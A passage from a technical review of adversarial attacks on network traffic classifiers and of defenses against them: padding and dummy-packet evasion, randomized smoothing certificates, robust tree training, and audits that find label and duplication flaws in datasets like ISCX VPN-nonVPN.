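Here η sets the size of the update, and Clip keeps every value within the range allowed for traffic. The update was repeated 1,000 or 2,000 times. The flow's original content is unchanged, so the receiver can recover it if its software can recognise and remove the additions.

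The targets were one-dimensional CNNs that sorted ISCX traffic into chat, email, file transfer, streaming, peer-to-peer file sharing and voice calls. The researchers attacked one class at a time and measured recall on that class.

| Input | Accuracy without attack | Addition | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes of one packet, with transport header | 88.1% | Padding at the start of the payload, 10% more data | Below 25% for every class |
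| Bytes of one packet, payload only | 66.7% | Padding at the start of the payload, 30% more data | Below 3% for every class |
| Bytes of the first ten packets, with transport headers | 81.5% | One dummy packet with 500 bytes | Below 3.52% for every class |
| Bytes of the first ten packets, payload only | 80.6% | One dummy packet with up to 1,000 bytes | Almost 0%, except for peer-to-peer |
| Sizes of the first 100 packets | 76.2% | Five dummy packets | Below 11.65% for chat, email and peer-to-peer |
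| Inter-arrival times of the first 100 packets | 76.5% | Seven dummy packets | Below 16.4% for chat, peer-to-peer and voice |

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that classifiers that take a flow's content as input were the least robust, because one dummy packet was enough to fool them and added little traffic. The sender controls all of a dummy packet's content, so the attack can choose hundreds of input values freely, but it can set only one value per packet when the input is packet sizes or inter-arrival times.

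Against packet classifiers, padding at the start of the payload worked better than padding at the end. The researchers' explanation is that many protocols have a fixed structure at the start, while the end often holds data that varies from packet to packet. When the input included the transport header, randomising the port numbers alone also reduced recall considerably for chat, email and streaming, which shows that this CNN relied partly on the ports.

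As a control, the researchers inserted random values instead of computed ones. Dummy packets of random sizes sharply reduced the packet-size classifier's recall for chat, email and peer-to-peer traffic. For file transfer, streaming and voice, computed sizes were much more effective than random ones.

Computed and random inter-arrival times had similar effects in most classes. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues think this is because they limited the dummy packets' gaps to between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds to avoid long delays, while gaps in the data go up to 180 seconds. The low recall in these tests may therefore be due more to the presence of extra packets than to their exact timing.

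Adding packets can also make traffic easier to recognise. The inter-arrival-time classifier's recall on streaming traffic fell until the seventh dummy packet was added, then began to rise. This happened because the added packets extended a burst from the server, and long server bursts are typical of streaming.

The changes computed on these CNNs also worked against six stacked autoencoders, another type of neural network, across all three kinds of input. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested no classical classifier, so their results show how fragile CNNs can be under realizable changes, but not whether trees or nearest neighbours would do better on the same bytes or packet series. The test sets were also small, with only about 80 flows each of email and peer-to-peer traffic for the flow classifiers.

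Adding a few dummy packets should change some flow statistics less than it changes the first packets of a series. If a flow has 1,000 gaps totalling 50 seconds, adding five dummy packets within the flow lowers the mean gap only from 0.0500 to 0.0498 seconds. But a single small packet can set a new minimum packet size, and the mean gap changes much more in a short flow. A classifier that uses averages over long flows may therefore resist this kind of attack, whether it is a forest or a neural network.

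### Attackers who cannot see the next packet

In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) measured how much an attack depends on knowing future packets. Their classifiers imitate a censor that decides from at most the first 30 packets of a connection. The attacker runs software on the user's computer and on a relay beyond the censor. Each end can pad and delay the packets it sends but cannot add, remove or reorder packets. An attack succeeds only if the censor mistakes the traffic for a particular permitted application.

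In one condition, the attack had access to all the early packets before selecting any changes. In the other, it had access only to past and current packets and had to finalize each change before the next packet appeared. The table shows the mean success rates on two datasets.

| Dataset | Later packets known in advance | Later packets hidden |
|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% |

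Knowing the later packets in advance helps because all changes to a connection count toward the same limits on delay and added data. For example, if a sender may delay a connection by 0.1 seconds in total, foresight lets the sender save the whole delay for the fifth packet, where it would change the classifier's answer. Without this knowledge, the sender may use the delay on the second packet, where it has little effect.

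BAP's success rate also fell when Wu and colleagues tested it with later packets hidden, to 15.48% on VANT and 4.11% on UTMobileNet. They treat the success rate with full knowledge as an upper limit for their setting, not as a prediction of what an attacker could achieve on a live connection.

This affects how to read the PANTS results, because the PANTS solver also receives the complete flow before it chooses the first delay, and its application data also come from UTMobileNet. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the end-host attacker in PANTS could add packets and needed only to cause any wrong label, which makes success much easier. Still, the success rates of 81% to 99.8% against the neural networks probably overstate what the same attacker could do during a live chat or call. They are more realistic for a file transfer, where the sender has all the data from the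 start.

An attacker who can add packets may need to know less about the packets still to come. The universal perturbations of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used no such knowledge, yet one dummy packet defeated the CNNs that read the bytes of a flow's first ten packets. An attacker who can only pad or delay packets has to work with those the application produces.

Wu and colleagues average their main results over four classifier architectures, so the fall in the success rate cannot be used to rank deep and classical models. Testing PANTS's random forest and perceptron against an attacker who cannot see future packets would be a more useful comparison, because both models use the same flow statistics. These statistics often depend on the whole flow, so the attacker would have to choose each delay without knowing the final mean or maximum.

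## Certified guarantees and robust training

PANTS, like most attacks, can fail to find a change that fools the classifier even when one exists. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a single input, no change within a stated budget can alter the classifier's answer. Researchers can compute certificates for both deep and classical traffic classifiers, and have developed training methods that make both kinds harder to fool. The gains from these methods are often larger than the differences between deep and classical models in the experiments described so far, so a ranking of models trained without them may change when they are used.

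### Upper and lower limits on robustness

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that when a classifier withstands an attack, this usually shows only that the attack found no error. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate covers the whole perturbation budget.

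Together, the two limits can show which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose classifier A keeps 75% accuracy under an attack and has certificates for 60% of the inputs, while classifier B's figures are 50% and 30%. A is more robust at this budget, even against attacks not yet invented, because its lowest possible robust accuracy (60%) is above B's highest (50%). If B had kept 65% accuracy under attack, the order would be uncertain.

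Exact certification methods, such as the mixed-integer program for tree ensembles, always determine whether a harmful change exists. Conservative methods certify only inputs they can prove robust, and they may miss some robust ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (neuron outputs). The perceptron that Maarouf and colleagues trained has only 340 hidden neurons, so it may be feasible to compare its robustness exactly with that of their decision tree. This would remove the doubt about whether each attack suited its target.

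### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a conservative method that works with any classifier. To label a flow x, the operator makes many copies, adds random noise to the features of each copy, runs the original classifier f on all of them, and takes the most common answer. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

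The noise η is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change to x with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

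The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the flow by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it assigns class A to a share pA of the original cloud, so we have to consider the f that would lose the most votes after the shift. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original flow. After the shift, A's share of the votes is

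Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA. With the numbers above, a change of length 0.3 could at worst reduce A's share from 90% to 75%, so the prediction would still be A. The result is also tight, meaning that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

We can check the certified radius on the linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The chat flow at (0.3, 0.5) has a score of 0.6. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the flow gives the score a standard deviation of 1.12, so the classifier labels about 70% of the noisy copies "chat". The certified radius is then 0.27, exactly the distance to the boundary that DeepFool found. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's answers, so it does not make the classifier more robust.

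The proof assumes nothing about the classifier f and uses no gradients. Smoothing can therefore certify a decision tree, a KNN classifier and a transformer in the same way, and gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Smoothing can make a tree more robust by removing detail. For example, a decision tree might label a flow "streaming" if x₁ is between 0.15 and 0.30 and "chat" otherwise. A chat flow at x₁ = 0.31 is only 0.01 from being misclassified. With σ = 0.5, about 88% of its noisy copies fall outside the streaming band, so the smoothed tree labels it "chat" with a certified radius of 0.59. But the band is so narrow that no flow has more than 12% of its noisy copies inside it, so the smoothed tree never labels any flow "streaming". With σ = 0.05, it still labels flows in the middle of the band "streaming", but the chat flow's certified radius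 falls to 0.01.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet. The table shows, for each radius, the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy.

| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

Smoothing also takes more computation. For most classifiers, the operator must estimate pA from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 100 noisy copies of a flow all receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above 0.933. With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to 0.75. The limit rises to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. Running a small decision tree a thousand times for each flow may be feasible on a busy network where running a transformer that often is not. For ensembles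 of trees with one split each, the probabilities can be computed exactly, without sampling.

### Matching the noise to the sender's options

A certified L2 radius often protects against smaller changes than it seems to. An attacker who can change each of n features by up to ε can produce a total change with an L2 length of ε√n, so the radius must be at least that large. For the 83 features and the budget of 0.30 that Rajhans and Khawarev used, the required radius is 2.73, more than four times the 0.64 in the example. If the attacker could change only four of those features, a radius of 0.6 would be enough.

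*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) therefore adds noise only to features that the attacker can change directly. It also trains its detector, which is based on a large language model, to give stable answers under this noise. This is meant to make the detector abstain less often than it would with equal noise on every feature. The certified radii range only from 0.05 to 0.15, and some of the features are binary flags. The paper calls the guarantee conservative for flags because a budget of 0.15 cannot flip one, but this means the certificate does not cover an attacker who does flip a flag.

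*BARS* (2023) instead fits the shape and scale of the noise to the classifier's decision boundary. This suits traffic features because noise that hardly affects one feature may erase the useful information in another. In a comparison that included no classical classifiers, the method gave tighter guarantees than its baselines on three kinds of deep-learning system: an intrusion detector trained without examples of attacks, a detector of changes in the data over time, and a supervised multiclass classifier.

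Adding noise to individual values handles dummy packets poorly. If the client inserts a 100-byte packet after the first one, a flow with packet sizes 200, −1400, −1400 becomes 200, 100, −1400, −1400. The second value changes by 1,500 and the fourth, previously a filler zero, by 1,400. The L2 change is about 2,050, whereas padding the first packet by the same 100 bytes would produce an L2 change of 100.

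Randomly deleting packets gives a guarantee against inserted dummy packets. Suppose each noisy copy drops every packet with probability q, and the gaps are measured between the packets that remain. If a sender inserts m dummy packets, a copy loses all of them with probability qᵐ and then looks like a copy of the original flow. If class A received a share pA of the votes on the original flow, it therefore keeps at least qᵐpA. With q = 0.9 and pA = 0.95, this bound is 50.5% for six dummy packets and 45% for seven, so class A is guaranteed a majority for up to six. However, the classifier has to recognise flows from, on average, a tenth of their packets.

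Adding Gaussian noise to the packets that remain can cover padding and delay at the same time. If the padding and delay have a combined L2 norm of 0.2σ, the Gaussian bound reduces pA from 0.95 to 0.926, and the guarantee covers five dummy packets instead of six.

### CertTA

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, developed a more elaborate method that covers both kinds of change. When it generates noisy copies, it takes account of additive changes (padding and delay) and discrete ones (such as inserted packets), and it derives a region of guaranteed robustness from the classifier's answers. The researchers applied it to six models:

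- kFP, a method for recognising websites that is based on a random forest
- supervised versions of Kitsune and Whisper, which also exist as anomaly detectors
- DFNet, a convolutional neural network
- YaTC and TrafficFormer, two pre-trained transformers

The models' inputs include flow statistics, packet series and raw bytes. The tests used two datasets, one containing DNS over HTTPS traffic, and three attacks, including Amoeba, that combine several kinds of change. Yan and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than those from *BARS* and RS-Del, a method based on random deletion. They also report "very minimal performance reductions on clean traffic", much smaller than the reductions Cohen and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

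These claims compare certification methods. They show that certificates are practical for both classical and deep models, but a better certificate for each model does not show whether kFP or a transformer is more robust. Ranking the models would require comparing their certified accuracies at the same limits on padding, delay and inserted packets, and checking those accuracies against accuracy under attack.

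Yan and colleagues also combined certified classifiers with anomaly detectors. They say small changes to the traffic are likely to stay within the region where the classifier's answer is guaranteed, while large ones make the traffic look abnormal. The combination had a consistently high success rate against attacks of different strengths.

### What a certificate leaves open

An anomaly detector is useful because a certificate applies to the flow that arrives, which the sender may already have altered. The chat flow in the linear example is 0.27 from the boundary. A sender who moves it by 0.77 in the same direction places it 0.5 inside the streaming region, where the classifier misclassifies it and certifies the wrong answer with a radius of 0.5. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that describing robustness as "guaranteed" can create security risks if users expect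 more than certificates provide. They also find that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

Certified accuracy on a test set may not carry over to later traffic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, argue that a guarantee around most test inputs is of little use once the data have changed, which is common in security. They instead enforce rules that hold for every possible input. One such rule, monotonicity, requires that increasing a given feature never makes the classifier rate an input as less malicious. Their method searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, retrains the classifier to correct that case, and repeats until it can prove that no such pair exists.

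They trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five such rules. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of ordinary XGBoost, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. A similar rule for a network malware detector could prevent padding from lowering the alarm score. Such a rule would be harder to write for a classifier of chat, email and streaming, because padding that makes a flow look less like chat may make it look more like streaming.

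### Adversarial training of neural networks

Cohen and colleagues consider adversarial training the most successful of the neural network defenses that offer no guarantee. It approximately solves the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. For each batch of training flows, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered flows. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With seven PGD steps, each batch requires seven extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

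In the two-feature example, an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can raise the chat flow's loss from 0.44 to 0.55. Adversarial training is designed to reduce the loss under attack, 0.55, rather than the 0.44 used in ordinary training. It can move the boundary further from the flow or reduce weights that help the attacker more than they help the classifier.

The effect of adversarial training depends on the changes used to make the training examples. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt by Kantchelian and colleagues to harden tree ensembles by training on altered examples. The ensembles became more robust to attacks that could alter only a few features, but noticeably less robust to attacks measured in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning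 Attacks*, which covers traffic from connected household devices, criticises standard adversarial training for using unrealistic changes. The PANTS experiments support this criticism, since retraining on flows that could actually be sent worked better than training on unrestricted PGD examples.

An attacker can also adapt to a hardened classifier. Wu and colleagues let the censor and the NetGuise attack retrain in turn for four rounds. When later packets were known in advance, NetGuise still made the censor classify 43.5% of the flows as the chosen permitted application, compared with 17.8% for the strongest competing attack. Retraining against the weaker attack alone would have made the censor look more secure than it was.

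### Robust splits in decision trees

A decision tree has no gradient to train with, so the developer has to change how the algorithm chooses its splits. Ordinary training picks the feature j and threshold η with the best score S, such as the largest fall in entropy. The method in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* picks the split with the best score after the most damaging change to the training data:

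j*, η* = arg max over j, η of [ min over I′ of S(j, η, I′) ].

Here I′ is any version of the training examples at the node in which no feature value has changed by more than ε. Only examples within ε of the threshold can change sides. Twenty such examples can be distributed between the two branches in about a million ways, so the algorithm approximates the worst case instead of checking every combination.

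The paper illustrates the difference with ten points in two dimensions. A split on the first feature classifies 80% of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could reduce the split's accuracy to zero. A split on the second feature is 70% accurate whatever the attacker does. An ordinary tree uses the first split, while a robust tree uses the second.

*Treant* (2019) follows a similar principle. When an attacker could move an example to either side of a split, the algorithm counts the larger of the two possible losses. It then sends the example down the branch with that loss, so that later splits also account for the attacker.

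An L∞ budget allows each feature to rise or fall by the same amount, but these changes are not equally easy for someone sending traffic. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the developer set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature. For each candidate split, their algorithm goes through the examples that could cross the threshold and puts each one on the side that makes the split worse.

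In an invented example of the effect, three streaming flows have mean gaps of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 seconds, and three chat flows have mean gaps of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.70 seconds. The sender can only delay packets, which raises the mean gap by up to 0.20 seconds.

| Threshold between streaming and chat | Accuracy without attack | Worst accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 seconds | 100% | 67% |
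| 0.50 seconds | 83% | 83% |

With a threshold of 0.30 seconds, added delay can push two of the streaming flows across it. With a threshold of 0.50 seconds, it can't push any across, but the tree mislabels one chat flow even without added delay. If the developer had assumed that the sender could also shorten the gap by 0.20 seconds, the worst-case accuracy at 0.50 seconds would have appeared to be only 67%, and training might have rejected the better threshold.

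Without the separate limits, the same algorithm increased the average L∞ change needed to fool the model to 2.78 times that for ordinary training with boosted trees, and 3.52 times with random forests. Compared with the earlier robust trees, the factors were 1.25 and 1.7. These are averages over four benchmark datasets, measured with the exact attack, so a weak search cannot explain the gains. With separate limits, the best detector of spam links on Twitter was 10.6 times as costly to evade as an ordinary one. Assuming a stronger attacker during training generally reduced accuracy, but did not always make the trees more robust.

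### Whether hardening changes the order

Tree ensembles and neural networks can both become much more robust. The factors of 2.78 and 3.52 are large enough to matter for tree ensembles, which were the easiest models to fool in the digit experiments of Kantchelian and colleagues. Neural networks have also gained a great deal on images, as shown by the digit network that Mądry and colleagues hardened. These results come from different data and measures, so they do not show which family gains more.

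A robustness ranking of models found without hardening may not hold after hardening. In the PANTS experiments on application traffic, attack success rates against the forest and the perceptron may have differed by little more than one percentage point, while retraining reduced success rates by more than half on average. The less robust of the two models could therefore overtake the other if it benefited only slightly more from retraining.

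Choosing inputs carefully can also harden both deep and classical classifiers. Wu and colleagues found that evasion fell substantially when the censor observed more packets or relied less on features that the sender can directly change.

Whether an operator should harden a classifier depends on how many senders will try to evade it. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that only a fraction of malware creators will alter their code to evade a given detector, and its training method lets the developer set this fraction, ρ. The invented figures below show how the fraction can affect the choice between two models. The last two columns give the overall accuracy if 10% or 50% of the traffic is adversarial.

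| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Overall, ρ = 10% | Overall, ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| A, hardened | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| B, ordinary training | 92% | 50% | 87.8% | 71.0% |
| B, hardened | 91% | 55% | 87.4% | 73.0% |

At 10%, ordinary training gives the best result, and A is the better model. At 50%, unhardened B is better than unhardened A, but hardened A is better than both versions of B. A comparison of unhardened models, such as the one by Maarouf and colleagues, therefore suits an operator who expects little evasion or cannot retrain the classifier. An operator who expects many senders to adapt should compare the best hardened version of each model, under the same limits on what a sender can do.

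## Audits of the datasets

Robustness comparisons assume that test flows are correctly labeled and absent from the training data. Recent audits found that public traffic datasets, including ISCX VPN-nonVPN, often violate these assumptions. Some flows are mislabeled, some are duplicated in the training data, and some contain addresses or header fields that reveal their class.

The auditors measured accuracy on unaltered traffic, not under attack, so the effect on robustness must be inferred. Copies in the training data, for instance, can make a nearest-neighbour classifier look either more or less robust than it is. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison by Maarouf and colleagues on a cleaned version of ISCX.

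### Unencrypted and mislabelled flows

In *SoK*, the 2025 survey of traffic classifiers, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues checked the sessions in five public datasets for encryption protocols such as TLS and QUIC.

| Dataset | Sessions counted as unencrypted |
|---|---|
| ISCX VPN-nonVPN | 98.9% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware and ordinary applications) | 94.7% |
| ISCXTor2016 | 89.3% |
| Cross-Platform Application | 69.7% |
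| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (website visits) | 0% |

The ISCX figure counts sessions, so a two-packet name lookup has the same weight as an hour of video. It may also count VPN tunnels as unencrypted if they use a protocol other than TLS or QUIC, even though an observer could not read their contents.

Unencrypted traffic in a dataset matters most for classifiers that take raw bytes. Such a classifier can learn the text of an unencrypted protocol, and an attack on it then measures how easily a sender can alter that text. A classifier that takes flow statistics does not receive the text, but it still learns the timing of name lookups and other background traffic.

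*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori et al., 2025) found that 5% of the packets in ISCX belong to protocols unrelated to any of its classes, such as DHCP, which assigns addresses to computers. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) reports only 966 separate VPN flows after removing plaintext and unrelated traffic. Maarouf and colleagues used 9,793 records from the VPN part, although the two studies probably divided the traffic into flows differently. If half of the 966 flows are used for testing, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, which could hide a small difference in robustness.

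The labels in ISCX come from whole recordings, so a connection that the operating system opened in the background could receive the label of the application being recorded. *SoK: Where Do Flow Labels Come From?* (Huang and Yang, 2026) examined this practice across 14 benchmarks and measured its effect on CipherSpectrum, a dataset of website visits built by Wickramasinghe and colleagues. About 60% of its 123,000 sessions went to servers other than the visited site's own. When these sessions were labeled with the visited site's name, a measure of how often indistinguishable sessions had conflicting labels was 0.42. Labeling each session in the same traffic by the server it contacted reduced the measure to 0.02.

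Conflicting labels limit accuracy. If ten flows look identical to a classifier, and six carry the label "chat" and four "voice", it can get at most six right. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, computed the resulting limit for a whole dataset as

maximum accuracy = (N_unique + N_same + Σ M(Cᵢ)) / N.

Here N is the number of flows, N_unique is the number that have no duplicates, and N_same is the number whose duplicates all have the same label. M(Cᵢ) is the size of the largest class in group i of identical flows with conflicting labels. The limit for traffic types was 94.5% on a version of ISCX with about 10,500 flows, from which other researchers had removed broadcasts and other noise.

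Huang and Yang report ceilings of only 56% to 76% for public benchmarks with inherited labels. These ceilings are for balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) and are based on different features, so they do not contradict the 94.5%.

A single wrong label can also bring the decision boundary closer to correctly labelled flows. Suppose a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has stored chat flows at x₁ = 0.30 and 0.40 and a streaming flow at 1.00. An attacker has to move a new chat flow from 0.31 to just past 0.70 to change its predicted class, a shift of about 0.39. If the stored flow at 0.40 is mislabelled "streaming", the nearest boundary is at 0.35, and a shift of just over 0.04 is enough.

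A decision tree grown without a limit can have the same problem, because it also fits single flows. KNN with a larger k, or a neural network that has not memorised a mislabelled flow, may be unaffected by it. Wrong labels may therefore make models that fit every training flow look more fragile than they would be with correct labels.

### Test flows with copies in the training data

Jerabek and colleagues searched 12 datasets for flows with identical packet sequences. In more than half of the datasets, over 50% of the flows were redundant. Duplicates occur naturally because protocols determine much of what is sent and different people send the same requests to the same servers. When researchers split such data at random, many test flows have an identical flow in the training set.

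Suppose 30% of the test flows have a near-copy in the training set, and a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labels all of these and 70% of the rest. Its reported accuracy is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, nine percentage points higher than its accuracy on new traffic. If an attack lowers its accuracy on new flows to 35%, the reported accuracy under attack also depends on how many of the copied flows it still labels correctly.

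| | Flows with a near-copy | New flows | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| Attack, copied flows as easy to alter as new ones | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Attack, most copied flows stay correct | 90% | 35% | 51.5% |

The classifier loses 35 points of accuracy on new traffic. If the copied flows are as easy to alter as new ones, it appears to lose 44 points because its reported starting accuracy was inflated. If most copied flows are still classified correctly after being altered, it appears to lose only 27.5 points.

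Copied flows are likely to stay correctly classified under a small perturbation budget. For the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with stored flows at (0, 0) and (1, 0), a copy of either is 0.5 from the boundary, while the new flow at (0.4, 0) is 0.1 from it. If 30% of the test flows are copies with a margin of 0.5 and the rest are new flows with a margin of 0.1, the mean minimal perturbation is 0.22, more than twice the value for new flows alone.

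Copied flows may raise a neural network's accuracy less. If the network labels 85% of the copied flows and 75% of the new ones correctly, its overall accuracy is 78%. The nearest-neighbour classifier then appears slightly more accurate, although the network is five points more accurate on new flows.

The way a dataset is split can greatly change a classifier's measured accuracy. Jerabek and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIC-DoHBrw, a dataset of encrypted DNS lookups. Its accuracy was 98.7% after a random split, but 79.6% when the training and test flows involved different IP addresses. On CESNET-QUIC22, its accuracy was 79.4% after a random split. When it was trained on one week and tested on each of the next three, its accuracy was 75.5%, 71.9% and 71.0%. Copies do not explain all of these drops, because traffic to new servers or from later weeks also differs from the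 training traffic. For example, Google changed the certificates for most of its services during the first test week.

Splitting a single flow between training and test data creates a similar problem. TCP, which carries most web traffic, numbers the bytes of each connection from a random starting value, so all packets of one flow have numbers in a narrow range. A model that has seen some packets of a flow can recognise the others by these numbers. Zhao and colleagues found that previous work on classifying single packets had split the data this way. Published accuracies for pre-trained packet classifiers reach 98%, but five of these models recognised 120 websites with an accuracy of only 28% to 44% when Zhao and colleagues kept all packets of each flow on the same side of the split.

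Cutting long connections into pieces can also leak information between training and test sets. *Binary VPN Traffic Detection Using Wavelet Features and Machine Learning* (Razooqi and Pekar, 2025) used VNAT, another dataset of traffic with and without a VPN, and cut its connections every 41 seconds. This turned 57 VPN chat connections into 5,751 flows, about 100 per connection. The researchers trained on 80% of the flows and tested on the rest. If they assigned flows at random, almost every long chat connection had flows in both sets, and the random forest's F1 score of 99% is weak evidence of how well it classifies connections it has not seen. ISCX may have the same fault, since its flow records use timeouts of 15 to 120 seconds.

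### Addresses and other fields that give the class away

Wickramasinghe and colleagues hid individual fields from two pre-trained transformers, ET-BERT and YaTC, and retrained the models each time. They used ten classes from each of two datasets of modern encrypted traffic.

| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 96% | 90% |
| Hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports replaced with random values | 51% | 62% |

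The figures above are averages over 12 ways of selecting bytes from the traffic. ET-BERT's accuracy was 91% and YaTC's was 93% with the input formats their developers had chosen. These fell to 59% and 68% when the researchers also randomised other misleading fields, such as TCP's byte numbers and timestamps.

The encrypted content itself was of little use for classification. ET-BERT classified 9% to 14% of the samples correctly from encrypted payloads alone, where guessing would give 10%. YaTC classified 22% to 38% correctly, but its accuracy rose in every test when the researchers overwrote all encrypted bytes with the same value, which left only the payload's length to learn from.

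Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on addresses and ports in CSTNET-TLS1.3. Leaving these fields in the input raised ET-BERT's average F1 score from 60.0% to 85.2% and YaTC's from 74.4% to 92.9%.

Because the field was hidden before training, the retrained ET-BERT could learn other patterns. A model trained with real addresses and then attacked with false ones may have learned little besides the addresses, so its accuracy could fall below 51%.

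Whether a model that relies on an address looks robust depends on whether the attack may change it, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Model | No attack | Attack on timing only | Attack on timing and addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, relies on addresses | 98% | 97% | 5% |
| B, relies on timing | 85% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose classifier A relies on IP addresses and classifier B does not. A would be much more robust than B if the attack may not change addresses, and much less robust if it may. This difference comes from the features the models learned, so it would not show whether A's architecture is more robust than B's. The success of Rust-Nguyen and Stamp's attack on a random forest may also reflect the features the model learned rather than its architecture, because its inputs included parts of the IP addresses.

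The presence of encryption can also reveal the class. *When a RF Beats a CNN and GRU, Together* (Lichy, Bader and colleagues, 2022) combined malware traffic from USTC-TFC2016 with ordinary traffic from three other collections, including ISCX. Only 4.5% of the malware traffic used TLS, compared with 86.2% of the ordinary traffic. On a balanced test set, a rule that labels all traffic without TLS as malware would be right about 91% of the time. A malware author could defeat this rule by switching to TLS, but an attack limited to small changes in packet sizes or timings would not include that switch.

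### Simple and deep models on unaltered traffic

If faulty data favour complex models, a simple model should do comparatively well once researchers control for the faults, but the evidence is mixed.

Jerabek and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour classifier with the best published results on 15 tasks. The classifier compares the sizes and directions of at most the first 30 packets that carry data, and the gaps between them. On the partly cleaned ISCX data, it beat a CNN that likewise used only packet series, but it did not beat a deep model that also used payloads.

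| ISCX task | Nearest neighbours | CNN, packet series | Deep model with payloads | Maximum for packet series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 74.2% | 63.9% | 79.9% | 98.9% |
| Traffic type | 75.7% | 65.6% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| VPN or not | 91.6% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 98.9% |

The cleaned data still contained duplicates, and the researchers split the data at random, so copies of the same flow could appear in both the training and test sets. This particularly helps a nearest-neighbour classifier, which tended to perform better on datasets with a larger share of duplicates (rank correlation 0.74). On recordings of people using Google services, where no test flow had an exact copy in the training set, its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 80.5% for the best deep model.

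However, the best published model was a random forest or boosted trees in six of the 15 tasks, so a weak result for nearest neighbours doesn't mean that deep models beat all classical ones.

In Lichy and colleagues' malware experiments, a random forest and MalDIST, the best of four deep models, both separated malware from ordinary traffic with 99.6% to 100% accuracy. KNN did worst, with 96.5% to 98.5%. The forest was better than MalDIST at recognising malware families. But the data had shortcuts, such as the difference in TLS use, and the researchers' cleaning steps did not include removing duplicates.

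Lichy and colleagues also trained four tree-based models on one collection and tested them on the same malware family in another. For the Dridex family, accuracy ranged from 48% to 99%, but all four models scored 0% when the training and test collections were swapped. A classifier with near-perfect accuracy within one dataset can therefore fail completely on the same malware recorded elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues removed unrelated protocols and kept each flow's packets together. In their packet-level test on 120 websites, simple classifiers outperformed all the pre-trained models, including Pcap-Encoder, a transformer they had built to read packet headers.

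Liu and colleagues later reported the opposite. Their pre-trained model, AlignTraffic, beat simple classifiers by 6.0 to 30.7 percentage points in average F1 on four tasks. They too kept flows together, removed plaintext flows and hid addresses and ports.

Much of AlignTraffic's accuracy on websites comes from the unencrypted part of the handshake. Shuffling the payload bytes of the first packet lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while shuffling those of the next four packets lowered it only to 89.0%. The first packet usually comes from the server, so a user who controls only their own computer could not alter these bytes. The model might therefore withstand such a user but fail against an attacker who also runs the server. No published attack on AlignTraffic has tested this.

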